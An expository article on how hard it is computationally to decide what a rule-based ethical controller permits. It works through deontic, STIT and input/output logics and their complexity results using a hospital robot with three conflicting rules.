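# How hard is it to decide what a rule-based ethical controller permits?

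## What is being asked, and how difficulty is measured

A rule-based ethical controller is the part of an artificial agent that checks a proposed action against written norms before the agent carries it out. The agent might be a care robot, a self-driving ambulance or a program that releases medical records. The controller holds a finite list of norms, called the rule set, which may include priorities among them, and it permits or blocks the action. Much of the appeal of such rules in machine ethics, the field concerned with building moral standards into machines, is that people can read, debate and amend them.

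Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, treated Kant's categorical imperative as a procedure that a machine could run. The machine would test the maxim of an action (the general policy behind it) for consistency, with the help of some added rules, and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, compared the computing time needed to apply different ethical theories, and found that hedonism needs less than consequentialism or deontology, which need the same amount.

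A small example brings out most of what makes the checking hard. A hospital robot can give a drug, and its controller holds three rules:

- The consent rule: without consent, do not give the drug.
- The danger rule: if life is in danger, give it.
- The report rule: after giving the drug without consent, report it.

The patient is unconscious, has not consented and is in danger. May the robot give the drug?

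### Three questions that are easy to confuse

As it stands, this is a permission query, a question of whether a given rule set permits a given action in given circumstances. The question includes everything the controller needs: the three rules, the facts about this patient and a single action.

The robot will usually perform several actions, though, such as fetching the drug, giving it, reporting it and returning to its charging dock. A plan question is about the whole sequence. It is either whether the rules permit a given plan or whether any permitted plan reaches a goal, such as getting a patient out of danger. Checking each step separately is not enough. No rule forbids the robot to dock and switch off, but if it does so right after giving the drug without consent, it leaves out the required report. Finding a plan also involves a search, and with ten possible actions there are a million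 sequences of six.

Program verification means determining whether a program will obey the norms in every situation it can meet, rather than in a single decision. This includes all patients, sensor readings and orders of events. Engineers often settle for model checking, which tests whether a formula holds in one given model of the system. The result applies to the robot only as far as the model resembles it. No algorithm can solve the verification problem for all programs, for reasons that go back to the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops).

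Writers on the subject often treat these three questions as one. But a controller may answer every permission query within a millisecond even if nobody can verify the program that contains it. An undecidability theorem about programs is also not evidence that checking one action against a list of rules is hard.

### What "may" means

The vocabulary comes from deontic logic, the study of reasoning about obligation and permission. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* dates the academic discipline to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. People compared obligation with necessity, and permission with possibility, long before that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* starts from this comparison. Just as something is possible if its opposite is not necessary, an action is permitted if refraining from it is not obligatory. An action is forbidden if refraining from it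 is obligatory. In these terms, the danger rule makes it obligatory to give the drug, and the consent rule makes it obligatory not to.

The comparison with possibility captures only one sense of "permitted". An action is weakly permitted if the rules do not forbid it. It is strongly permitted if a permission for it can be derived from the rules. Some papers call these "negative" and "positive" permission. No rule mentions blinds, so opening the blinds in the patient's room is weakly but not strongly permitted.

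The drug itself is a less simple case, because two duties bind the robot at once and it cannot fulfil both. This is a normative conflict. The three rules give no order of priority, so the answer depends on a convention that somebody has to add. The table below assumes only that whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

| How the controller treats the clash | Weakly permitted? | Strongly permitted? |
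|---|---|---|
| The danger rule overrides the consent rule | yes | yes |
| The consent rule overrides the danger rule | no | no |
| Both rules stay in force | no | yes |
| The two rules cancel each other | yes | no |

If both rules stay in force, the drug is forbidden, but it is also strongly permitted because it is obligatory. Strong permission therefore does not imply weak permission. To interpret a theorem about "permission", one needs to know which sense it uses and how conflicts between rules are treated.

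Priorities also allow a new fact to overturn an earlier conclusion. The rules forbid the drug before the monitor shows any danger, but if the danger rule has priority, they no longer forbid it once the monitor does. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, unlike classical logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Powers warned that inference in a rule-based machine ethics might be non-monotonic.

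Suppose a different patient has refused the drug and is in no danger, but the robot gives it anyway and so breaks the consent rule. The report rule then acts as a contrary-to-duty rule, a norm for what an agent should do once it has broken another norm. It is not an exception to the consent rule, so a robot that reports has still done wrong, though less wrong than one that keeps quiet. For the unconscious patient, the report rule's role again depends on the priorities. If the danger rule overrides the consent rule, the robot has broken nothing, and the duty to report, which still holds as worded, is an ordinary duty. Three short rules are enough to produce both contrary-to-duty reasoning and normative conflict, which Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues treat as separate problems in *Deontic Logic*.

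### Decidability and the complexity classes

In the technical sense, a "problem" is an infinite family of questions of the same form, here covering all rule sets, circumstances and actions rather than one robot and one patient. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every one of these questions correctly in finite time. The permission query for the hospital robot is decidable because its rules mention only a few yes/no facts, so the controller could try every combination. A problem can be undecidable only if it involves something unbounded, such as programs that may run for ever. An undecidable problem can still have many easy instances, but no single algorithm gets all its instances right.

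For decidable problems, computer scientists count the simple operations a task needs and study how that count grows with the size of the input (Mole 2025, *Computational Complexity*). Thirty yes/no facts give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke 2023), a survey of ethical theories as computational problems, does the same calculation for a salad bar with 30 ingredients. A computer that tries a billion combinations a second needs about one second for 30 facts and about 37 years for 60. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size, such as n² or n³, and "tractable" means in P.

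Suppose first that the controller has all the facts and its rules are plain prohibitions with no priorities. It searches the list for a prohibition whose conditions all hold. A thousand rules with three conditions each require at most 3,000 look-ups. This version of the permission query is in P.

The record may instead leave 30 facts open, such as whether there is an allergy, a signed form or a doctor's order. If the controller counts the drug as forbidden only when every way of filling in these facts triggers some prohibition, then the drug is weakly permitted when at least one way triggers none. Nobody knows how to find such a way quickly in every case, but anyone who has one can prove that the drug is weakly permitted by writing down the 30 values and checking them against each prohibition. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly, as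 this one does.

The query is also as hard as anything in NP. The proof uses a reduction, a quick translation of one problem into another, which shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. Here the first problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether one assignment of true and false can satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause has three alternatives. The reduction turns each clause into a prohibition with the opposite conditions. For example, "consent, or danger, or a doctor's order" becomes "without consent, without danger and without a doctor's order, do not give the drug". A way of filling in the facts leaves the drug unforbidden exactly when it satisfies every clause. A fast algorithm for the permission query would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly and, through 3-SAT, every problem in NP. A problem that belongs to a class and is as hard as anything in it is called complete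 for that class, so this query is NP-complete.

The difficulty depends a good deal on the convention about open facts. A more cautious controller blocks the drug if *any* way of filling them in triggers a prohibition. This is easy to check if the open facts are independent of one another, because the controller only has to find one rule whose conditions the known facts do not already exclude.

For strong permission, the controller has a list of permissions ("with a signed form and a checked dose, the robot may give the drug"), and the problem is to decide whether, however the open facts turn out, at least one permission applies. A no answer has a short proof, namely one way of filling in the open facts so that no permission applies. Problems whose no answers have short proofs form the class coNP, the counterpart of NP, and this one is coNP-complete.

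If the robot can first make preparations, such as calling a nurse or paging a doctor, the question becomes whether it can choose them so that some permission applies however the remaining facts turn out. An algorithm can guess the preparations, but checking the guess is itself a coNP problem and takes a call to an NP solver. This puts the question in Σ2p, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Its counterpart at that level, Π2p, contains questions such as whether, for every way the facts might turn out, there are preparations under which no rule forbids the drug.

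PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial memory, however long it takes. A typical one is deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from one state of the ward to another. With 30 facts, even the shortest such sequence may pass through as many as 1,073,741,824 states, but the algorithm doesn't have to store them all. It tries each state as a possible midpoint and checks each half in the same way, reusing the memory from the first half for the second. After 30 halvings only single steps remain, so it holds a few dozen states at any moment.

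EXPTIME is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. One example is deciding whether the robot can keep to its rules forever, whatever patients and staff do. An algorithm can list all the states and remove those that break a rule. It then removes any state from which other people can force the robot into a removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. With n true-or-false facts, the list has 2ⁿ states, so the algorithm takes exponential time.

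P is contained in both NP and coNP, which are contained in both classes at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Those classes are contained in PSPACE, which is contained in EXPTIME. Membership in a class gives an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, and hardness for a class gives a lower bound. A lower bound alone can mislead, since the halting problem is NP-hard, as Stenseke notes, but no algorithm solves it.

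### What a worst-case result covers

All these classes measure the worst case. An algorithm counts as polynomial only if it stays within its bound on every input of a given size, so a hardness theorem means that every algorithm for the problem will exceed any such bound on some inputs. The theorem does not establish which inputs those are or how often they occur in a hospital.

Hardness does not matter for the three-rule robot, because an engineer can tabulate the few possible cases in advance. It starts to matter when part of the input grows, and its effect depends on which part. If a hospital fixes its rules and runs them against ever larger records, a theorem that needs a growing rule set does not apply. In the reduction from 3-SAT, the hardness comes entirely from the open facts, so a controller that requires complete information avoids it, though somebody then has to collect that information.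 Limiting each prohibition to two conditions also avoids it, because the corresponding problem with two alternatives per clause is in P.

Ordinary inputs are often easier than the worst ones. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that NP-complete problems could lack any fast general algorithm while SAT solvers, the programs engineers use for problems like 3-SAT, work well on the cases people care about.

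Still, the worst case matters in a controller, because someone who wants the robot to stall can feed it a record that is slow to evaluate, and because an emergency sets a deadline. The natural safeguard is a time limit, with refusal as the default. This is safe if every rule is a prohibition, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. It is not safe under the danger rule, which can require the robot to act. A robot that refuses to give the drug because its controller ran out of time breaks a rule, as does one that injects without consent.

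### Which results depend on P ≠ NP

An NP-hardness theorem shows that a fast algorithm for the problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. This rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Hardness for coNP, or for Σ₂ᵖ or Π₂ᵖ at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, rules one out under the same assumption, because all of these classes would equal P if P = NP. PSPACE-hardness rules one out if P ≠ PSPACE, which is a safer assumption because it follows from P ≠ NP and might be true even if P = NP.

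No EXPTIME-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. This follows from a 1960s theorem that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, and it doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Undecidability theorems are also unconditional.

A problem can be NP-complete without needing exponential time, even if P ≠ NP, though Stenseke describes the running time of intractable problems as exponential or worse. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the stronger claim that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false, and Anthropic published another proof soon after. A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time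 Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length, and the exponent in its running time is, up to a constant factor, n · log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n.

A permission query with open facts is a 3-SAT problem with one variable for each fact, so the new algorithm applies to it directly. The algorithm gives no improvement for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. This may also be true of permission queries in richer rule languages. A hospital is unlikely to notice a difference from the new algorithm. If the constant factor were 1 and the logarithms were to base two, the bound would be no better than 2ⁿ for between 16 and 65,536 open facts. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicted that no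 version of the algorithm would ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method in practical SAT solvers.

Konstantin Kakaes reported in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP was still open. Anthropic and OpenAI had each just proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. They showed that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries that differs from the determinant only in having no minus signs. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not settle P versus NP because circuits limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and the proof offers no technique for dealing with the full power of computation.

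A designer of controllers relies on P ≠ NP being true, and specialists disagree much less about that than about how near a proof is. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his probability that P ≠ NP to 96%. The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had brought his estimate to 95%. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". The following week, on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that he saw no good approach to a proof and did not expect to live to see one, "by man or machine".

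## Modal logics of obligation and agency

One way to give the hospital robot's rules an exact meaning is to treat "obligatory" as a modal operator, an expression that, like "necessarily", turns one statement into another. The simplest system of this kind, standard deontic logic, is the modal logic KD, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* explains.

KD's models consist of possible worlds. Each world w has a set of ideal worlds, in which everyone does all that w's norms require. The formula Op ("it is obligatory that p") is true at w if p is true in all of w's ideal worlds. An action p is permitted (¬O¬p) at w if it happens in at least one of them. KD also has an axiom, "No Conflicts", which excludes having both Op and O¬p. This amounts to requiring every world to have at least one ideal world.

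### Two duties and an inconsistent theory

Write c for "the patient has consented", d for "life is in danger", g for "the robot gives the drug" and r for "the robot reports it". The three rules become:

- Consent rule: ¬c → O¬g
- Danger rule: d → Og
- Report rule: (g ∧ ¬c) → Or

For the unconscious patient, the facts are ¬c and d. The consent rule then yields O¬g and the danger rule yields Og, which the axiom does not allow together. The rules and facts are therefore inconsistent, and in classical logic everything follows from an inconsistent theory. A controller that searched for proofs would prove that the robot must give the drug, that it must not, and that it must unplug the ventilator. Every action would be strongly permitted, because the controller could derive a permission for it, and no action would be weakly permitted, because the controller could also derive a prohibition.

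Deleting the axiom does not help much. A world may then have no ideal worlds, and Og and O¬g can both be true there. But every statement is vacuously true in all ideal worlds when there are none, so every action is still obligatory there. To prevent this, a logician also has to give up the principle that a duty to do p and a duty to do q together imply a duty to do both.

Another option is to put the whole rule inside the operator, as O(¬c → ¬g) and O(d → g). These formulas are consistent with the facts, but they imply only that in an ideal world the patient would have consented or would not be in danger. They do not determine what the robot should do for a patient who has not consented and is in danger.

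Contrary-to-duty rules cause problems even without the danger rule. Suppose the robot gives the drug to the patient who refused it and is in no danger. Then O¬g and Or both hold, so in every ideal world the robot withholds the drug and reports having given it. If the hospital adds the sensible rule that a robot which has not given the drug ought not to report giving it, O(¬g → ¬r), the theory becomes inconsistent as soon as the robot breaks the consent rule. Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963. Such problems led Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues to call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, since the logic is no longer the standard.

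### The cost of nested obligations

If a rule set avoids these problems, deciding whether it forbids the drug is a satisfiability problem. The drug is weakly permitted exactly when the rules, the facts and ¬O¬g are jointly satisfiable, meaning that some model makes them all true.

Satisfiability in KD is PSPACE-complete. The lower bound follows from a theorem Richard Ladner published in 1977. The problem is hard because operators can occur inside other operators. A typical PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether a statement like "for every value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ such that for every value of x₃ ..." is true, where each variable is either true or false. A deontic formula can encode such a statement with one level of nesting for each variable. For a "for every" variable, the formula includes a permission for x and another for ¬x, so the model must contain an ideal world where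 x is true and one where x is false. For a "there is" variable, the formula needs no such permissions, because KD's D axiom guarantees at least one ideal world, and x is either true or false there. Further clauses copy the values down from level to level, and the worlds at the last level must satisfy the rest of the statement.

Thirty "for every" variables force a tree-shaped model with at least 2³⁰ worlds at the bottom, though the formula's length grows only polynomially with the number of variables. An algorithm still needs little memory, because it can build the tree one branch at a time.

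The hospital's three rules contain no nested operators. For formulas like these, a model needs only the current world and about one ideal world for each permission, so it is small enough to check quickly. Satisfiability is then NP-complete, and deciding what follows from the rules is coNP-complete. The same is true for any fixed limit on nesting depth, because the number of worlds needed stays polynomial, though the exponent grows with the limit. If the number of different facts is also fixed, the time needed is linear.

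Deciding satisfiability also becomes easier if the same worlds count as ideal from every ideal world. "It ought to be that it ought to be that p" then reduces to "it ought to be that p", and satisfiability is NP-complete however deeply the operators are nested. The problem becomes harder again when there are two sources of norms, such as the hospital and the law, each with its own operator, because formulas that alternate between the two operators can't be reduced in this way.

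PSPACE-completeness is therefore a weak objection to using this logic in a controller. "The ward manager ought to ensure that the robot may call a doctor" nests two operators, and it is hard to think of a useful ward rule that nests five. The inconsistency is a much stronger objection, because it appears with two rules and one patient.

### Agents and their choices

Standard deontic logic also has no agents. Og means that the drug ought to be given, but it does not specify whether the robot or a nurse should give it. STIT logic, named after "seeing to it that", can specify the agent.

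At a given moment, each agent has several choices. Suppose the robot can give the drug or withhold it, and a nurse can do the same. Their choices form a four-cell table in which the robot picks the row and the nurse picks the column. The robot sees to it that something is true if it is true in every cell of the row the robot picks. If the robot gives the drug, the patient gets it whatever the nurse does, so the robot has seen to it that the patient gets the drug. If the robot withholds it and the nurse gives it, the patient gets the drug but the robot has not seen to it. A stricter version, deliberative STIT, also requires that the result was not inevitable, so nobody deliberately sees to it that the sun rises. Both versions assume that agents are independent, meaning that any choice by one agent is compatible with any choice by the others.

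A deontic STIT logic adds obligations for particular agents. Reasoning in STIT logic can be very hard even without obligations or operators for time. In *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) determined the complexity for individual agents. In *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) studied formulas about what groups bring about together.

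| Operators in the formula | Number of agents | Satisfiability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 1 | NP-complete | Balbiani and colleagues |
| Individual agents only | 2 or more | NEXPTIME-complete | Balbiani and colleagues |
| Groups that form a chain, each containing the one before | any fixed number | NP-complete | Herzig and Schwarzentruber |
| All groups | 3 or more | undecidable | Herzig and Schwarzentruber |

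NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. It contains EXPTIME, so no NEXPTIME-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

With one agent, every satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most quadratic in the formula's length. With two agents, it may need an exponentially large table. For example, a formula can number each row and column in binary, using n facts for each, and require every row to contain a cell whose column number is one higher than its row number. If it also requires every column to contain a cell whose row number equals its column number, then starting from row 0 forces 2ⁿ different rows. Balbiani and colleagues show that outcomes which agree on every part of the formula can be merged, so a satisfiable formula never needs more than exponentially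 many outcomes. An algorithm can guess a model of that size and check it.

### How groups encode an undecidable problem

The problem becomes undecidable because of a change in geometry. This is easiest to see with three agents (the robot, the nurse and a doctor) whose choices together determine the outcome.

1. Each outcome is a cell in a three-dimensional box, with one coordinate for each agent's choice.
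2. "The robot sees to it that φ" means that φ is true throughout a slice of the box, where the robot's coordinate stays fixed and the other two vary. "The robot and the nurse together see to it that φ" means that φ is true along a line, where only the doctor's coordinate varies. The three pairs of agents therefore provide three operators, one for each direction in the box.
3. A statement that doesn't depend on the doctor's coordinate describes a relation between the robot's choice x and the nurse's choice y.
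4. Two such relations, A and B, can be chained: x is related to y if there is some z such that A relates x to z and B relates z to y. The doctor's coordinate serves as scratch space for z. Two auxiliary statements, meant to be true where y = z and where x = z, move the values into place.
5. Chaining is associative, so the relations form a semigroup, a system with an associative multiplication. Conversely, any element s of a semigroup can be represented by the relation y = x·s. Equations between products thus become formulas about the box.
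6. No algorithm can decide, for every finite list of equations, whether the list implies another given equation in all semigroups. An algorithm for satisfiability in the box would do exactly that, so there is none.

Steps 3 to 6 are Roger Maddux's technique from 1980, which Kurucz restates in modal terms in *S5 × S5 × S5 lacks the finite model property*. S5 × S5 × S5 is the logic of the three directions in the box. The formula cannot force the auxiliary statements to express real equality, so Maddux counts relations as the same when they behave alike in products. This is enough to make the multiplication associative.

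Herzig and Schwarzentruber contributed the link to agency in steps 1 and 2. In their models, the agents' choices need not fix the outcome completely, so their construction adds a clause requiring the joint choice of all agents to settle every fact in the formula. The construction works for three or more agents, using the groups of "everyone but one". With only two agents, "everyone but the robot" is just the nurse, and the box shrinks to a table, for which satisfiability is decidable. Satisfiability is also decidable with three agents if the formulas mention them only individually, because slices are too coarse to replace lines in the construction.

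Weakening the assumptions about the three directions does not restore decidability. Hirsch, Hodkinson and Kurucz (2001), in *On modal logics between K × K × K and S5 × S5 × S5*, prove that every logic in that range is undecidable, including the weakest, K × K × K, which assumes nothing about how the worlds along each direction are connected.

The undecidability depends on the number of choices being unlimited. Kurucz gives a formula that is satisfiable only in infinite models. It describes two operations that cancel out in one order but not in the other, which is impossible on a finite set. It is possible on the whole numbers from 0 up, if subtracting one leaves 0 unchanged. Adding one and then subtracting one always returns the original number, but subtracting one and then adding one turns 0 into 1.

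On a real ward, by contrast, if the robot, the nurse and the doctor have at most ten options each, there are at most 1,000 joint choices, and an algorithm can in principle check every possible model for the facts in the formula. Lyon and van Berkel (2019), in *Automating Agential Reasoning*, study versions of individual STIT that limit the number of choices in this way. An engineer who knows the robot's options can impose such a limit without losing anything, so the theorem matters more for general-purpose reasoners about group agency than for any particular robot.

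### How little it takes

Without a limit on choices, even quite simple statements make the problem undecidable. In *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, Schwarzentruber and Semmling (2014) consider formulas with at most two levels of operators. The basic statements have the form "this group sees to it that χ", where χ contains no operators, and "can" statements mean that some combination of these is possible.

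Satisfiability is NP-complete for a fixed number of agents under either of two restrictions. The first allows "the robot and the nurse cannot save the patient" but doesn't allow a "can" statement to mention that a group does *not* see to something. The second allows "it is possible that the robot saves the patient and the nurse does not" but doesn't allow the denial of such a possibility. With neither restriction, the problem is undecidable. Schwarzentruber and Semmling state this for "more than 3 agents", but they may mean three or more, because they use much the same words for the 2008 theorem, which holds from three agents up.

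This matters for machine ethics because judgments of responsibility tend to combine the two kinds of statement. To excuse the robot, a controller might need to establish both that the robot did not see to it that the harm occurred and that no choice open to the robot would have prevented the harm.

Another way to avoid this difficulty is to reason only about what groups can achieve, not what they actually do. Coalition logic does this for the next moment, and its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete. Alternating-time temporal logic extends it to longer strategies, which makes satisfiability EXPTIME-complete. Herzig and Schwarzentruber point out that each of these logics fuses several STIT operators into one.

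Sun notes in *Input/Output STIT Logic for Normative Systems* that a system is still undecidable if it stores its norms outside the logic, as pairs of conditions and duties, and uses group STIT only to draw consequences. Even with an empty list of norms, the system must decide what follows in group STIT, which is already undecidable.

### Proof search for deontic STIT

Deontic STIT is decidable for individual agents. Earlier proofs of this relied on the existence of finite models. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) instead gives a proof-search algorithm that supports each answer with a proof or a countermodel. The algorithm starts from the assumption that the formula is false somewhere and derives what else would have to be true, adding new worlds as needed. If every line of reasoning ends in a contradiction, the steps form a proof. If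 one line reaches a point where nothing more needs to be added, it describes a countermodel.

The search could keep adding worlds forever, each a copy of an earlier one. Lyon and van Berkel therefore make the algorithm check for such loops, and they argue that searches without this check run into problematic cases.

They apply the procedure to three tasks: finding an agent's duties in a given situation, testing whether a choice complies with them (a permission query), and testing whether the agent can fulfil all of its duties together. The third test would have revealed the clash between the consent rule and the danger rule before the robot reached the ward. The search is guaranteed to end, but it may not end in time for a patient, since individual STIT is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents even without obligations.

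### Theorem provers in machine ethics

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello applied this kind of logic to robots in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* (2005). They took a deontic STIT logic based on John Horty's work, in which the value of outcomes determines what an agent ought to do, and encoded its rules of inference in Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs. A robot would act only if it could prove that its ethical code permits the action. This requires strong permission, and an advantage is that people can check the proof. But a system for building proofs is not yet a decision procedure. Lyon and van Berkel call the work an important first step towards automating deontic STIT.

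Bringsjord's group later moved to a far more expressive language, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It combines obligation with operators for belief, knowledge and intention, a theory of how events change the world, and quantifiers such as "for every patient". Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used it in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). According to this doctrine, an action with a harmful effect may be permissible if:

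- the action is not forbidden in itself;
- the good outweighs the harm by enough;
- the agent intends the good and not the harm;
- the harm is not a means to the good.

The formalization was tested on trolley problems. Diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person can satisfy the conditions, but pushing someone in front of the trolley does not, because that person's death is the means of stopping it.

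With quantifiers, the calculus includes first-order logic, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which first-order formulas are valid. If a conclusion follows, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the search may never stop.

Several conditions of double effect are negative, which puts it on the harder side of this divide. To show that an action is not forbidden in the weak sense, a controller must establish that no proof of a prohibition exists. In practice, the prover stops after some time and the controller treats the action as not forbidden, so it can miss a prohibition with a long proof. The trolley examples are small enough for this not to matter, and a version of the doctrine for finite plans avoids the problem by using a much less expressive language.

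### Checking one model instead of all of them

A formula is satisfiable if it is true in some model and valid if it is true in every model, whereas model checking tests whether it is true in one given model. If that model is finite, an algorithm can start with the formula's smallest parts and work up to the whole, marking the outcomes where each part is true. To evaluate "the robot and the nurse see to it that φ" at an outcome, the algorithm checks whether φ is marked at every outcome where both make the same choices as they do there.

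Checking whether a formula holds in a given finite model takes polynomial time, even for the full language of group STIT, whose satisfiability problem is undecidable. For a model with 1,000 outcomes and a formula with 50 parts, the algorithm makes at most 50 million look-ups, which take an ordinary computer well under a second.

The difficulty shifts to building the model and handling its size. Somebody has to list the agents, their options and the ideal outcomes, and 30 yes/no facts can describe a model with over a billion states. The answer also applies only to that model, whereas a proof from the rules covers every situation in which the rules and the stated facts hold, including ones nobody thought of.

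Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas used model checking for self-driving cars in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021). They also start from Horty's logic, in which each possible future has a value. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in some case. The car ought to see to it that φ if every undominated action guarantees φ. Their algorithm checks such obligations in a finite transition system (a graph of states and moves) with numerical weights, and they ran it on a car controller from the literature.

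They also used the logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an industry proposal for how self-driving cars should behave in traffic. When they formalized part of it, they found that some of its logical consequences were undesirable. Checking a single car could not have shown what follows from the rules in general.

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extend the approach to agents that learn from rewards in an uncertain environment. Obligations now depend on expected value. One algorithm checks whether the agent has the obligations its designers want, and another changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that the agent meets them. They tried both on small grid worlds and on finite models that approximate the behaviour of neural networks. For the neural networks, the answer is only as accurate as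 the approximation, because the algorithm never examines the network itself.

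## Norms as input and output pairs

In the modal logics of obligation, the robot's rules and the facts are formulas in the same theory, so two conflicting duties make the whole theory inconsistent. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, keeps the rules separate from the facts. It takes facts as input and uses the rules to produce obligations as output. Each rule, or norm, is an ordered pair (a, x) of ordinary propositional formulas and means "given a, x is obligatory".

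Sun and Robaldo, in *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic*, trace the philosophical motive for this separation to a dilemma that Jørgen Jørgensen posed in 1937. "The patient has consented" is true or false, but "Do not give the drug without consent" is neither, since a robot can only comply with it or violate it. If logic studies how truth passes from premises to conclusions, there seems to be no logic of norms. Input/output logic avoids the problem by never treating a pair as a formula, so its language has no way to negate a norm or nest one norm inside another.

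With c, d, g and r again standing for consent, danger, giving the drug and reporting it, the hospital's rule set becomes:

- Consent rule: (¬c, ¬g)
- Danger rule: (d, g)
- Report rule: (g ∧ ¬c, r)

### Four ways to derive obligations

Makinson and van der Torre defined four basic systems. For a rule set N and a set of facts A, the simplest is

out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))),

where Cn stands for everything that follows in classical logic. The formula works from the inside out. First take everything that follows from the facts. Then collect the x of every pair (a, x) whose condition a is among those consequences; such a rule "fires". Finally, add everything that follows from the collected duties. The facts themselves do not reappear in the output, so a patient's being in danger does not make the danger obligatory.

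The second system, out₂, adds reasoning by cases. Suppose an alarm means that a patient either has a fever or has fallen, and the ward has a rule for each case, both requiring the robot to call a nurse. In out₁ neither rule fires, because the facts do not establish which case holds. In out₂ the controller considers every way of filling in all the open facts, applies the rules to each, and keeps the duties common to all of them, which include calling a nurse.

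The third system, out₃, adds obligations to the input as if they were facts, until no further rule applies. If the hospital had only the danger rule and the report rule, out₁ would require the robot to give the unconscious patient the drug but not to report anything, because the robot has not yet given it. In out₃, the duty to give the drug becomes an input that triggers the report rule, so the robot has both duties. This assumes that the robot will fulfil its obligations. The fourth system, out₄, combines reasoning by cases with this reuse of obligations.

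### A contradictory output

With all three rules and the facts ¬c and d, the consent rule yields ¬g, the danger rule yields g, and the last step of out₁ derives everything from this contradiction. As in standard deontic logic, the robot ought to give the drug, withhold it and unplug the ventilator. The one improvement is that the contradiction stays in the output, so the rules and the patient's record remain usable, and a single consistency check reveals the problem.

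Refusing to combine duties that contradict each other is not enough to repair this, as Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre explain in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*. The duty to give the drug implies a weaker duty, to give the drug or unplug the ventilator. This weaker duty is consistent with the duty not to give the drug, so the two may combine, and together they imply that the robot ought to unplug the ventilator.

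Several of the systems that Olszewski and colleagues study therefore drop the rule that a duty implies a duty to do whatever logically follows from it. In the simplest of these, the robot has a duty to give the drug and a duty not to, but no duty concerning the ventilator follows. Without the rule, however, a duty to give the drug and record the time no longer implies a duty to give the drug.

### Dropping as few rules as possible

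In 2001, Makinson and van der Torre proposed a constrained version that keeps all the inferences and drops rules instead. It looks for maximal consistent subsets of the rule set, meaning subsets whose output is consistent but would become inconsistent if any other rule were added.

There are two such subsets for the unconscious patient. One contains the danger rule and the report rule, which together require the robot to give the drug. The other contains the consent rule and the report rule, which together forbid it. The report rule is in both subsets because it isn't involved in the conflict between the other two rules.

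The controller now needs a policy for combining the two. On the cautious reading, something is obligatory if every maximal subset makes it obligatory. On the bold reading, one subset is enough. (Logicians call these readings "skeptical" and "credulous".) If whatever is obligatory is also strongly permitted, and the hospital has issued no separate permissions, the answers under out₁ are:

| Question about the drug | Cautious | Bold |
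|---|---|---|
| Must the robot give it? | no | yes |
| Must the robot withhold it? | no | yes |
| Is giving it weakly permitted? | yes | no |
| Is giving it strongly permitted? | no | yes |

The cautious reading formalizes the idea that clashing rules cancel each other, while the bold reading formalizes the idea that both stay in force. Even the bold reading doesn't produce a single duty to give *and* withhold the drug, because no one subset implies it.

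Under out₃, the cautious reading retains a little more. One subset now yields the duties to give the drug and to report it, and the other yields the duty to withhold it. Both imply that the robot should either withhold the drug or report it, so a robot that does give the drug still has a duty to report it.

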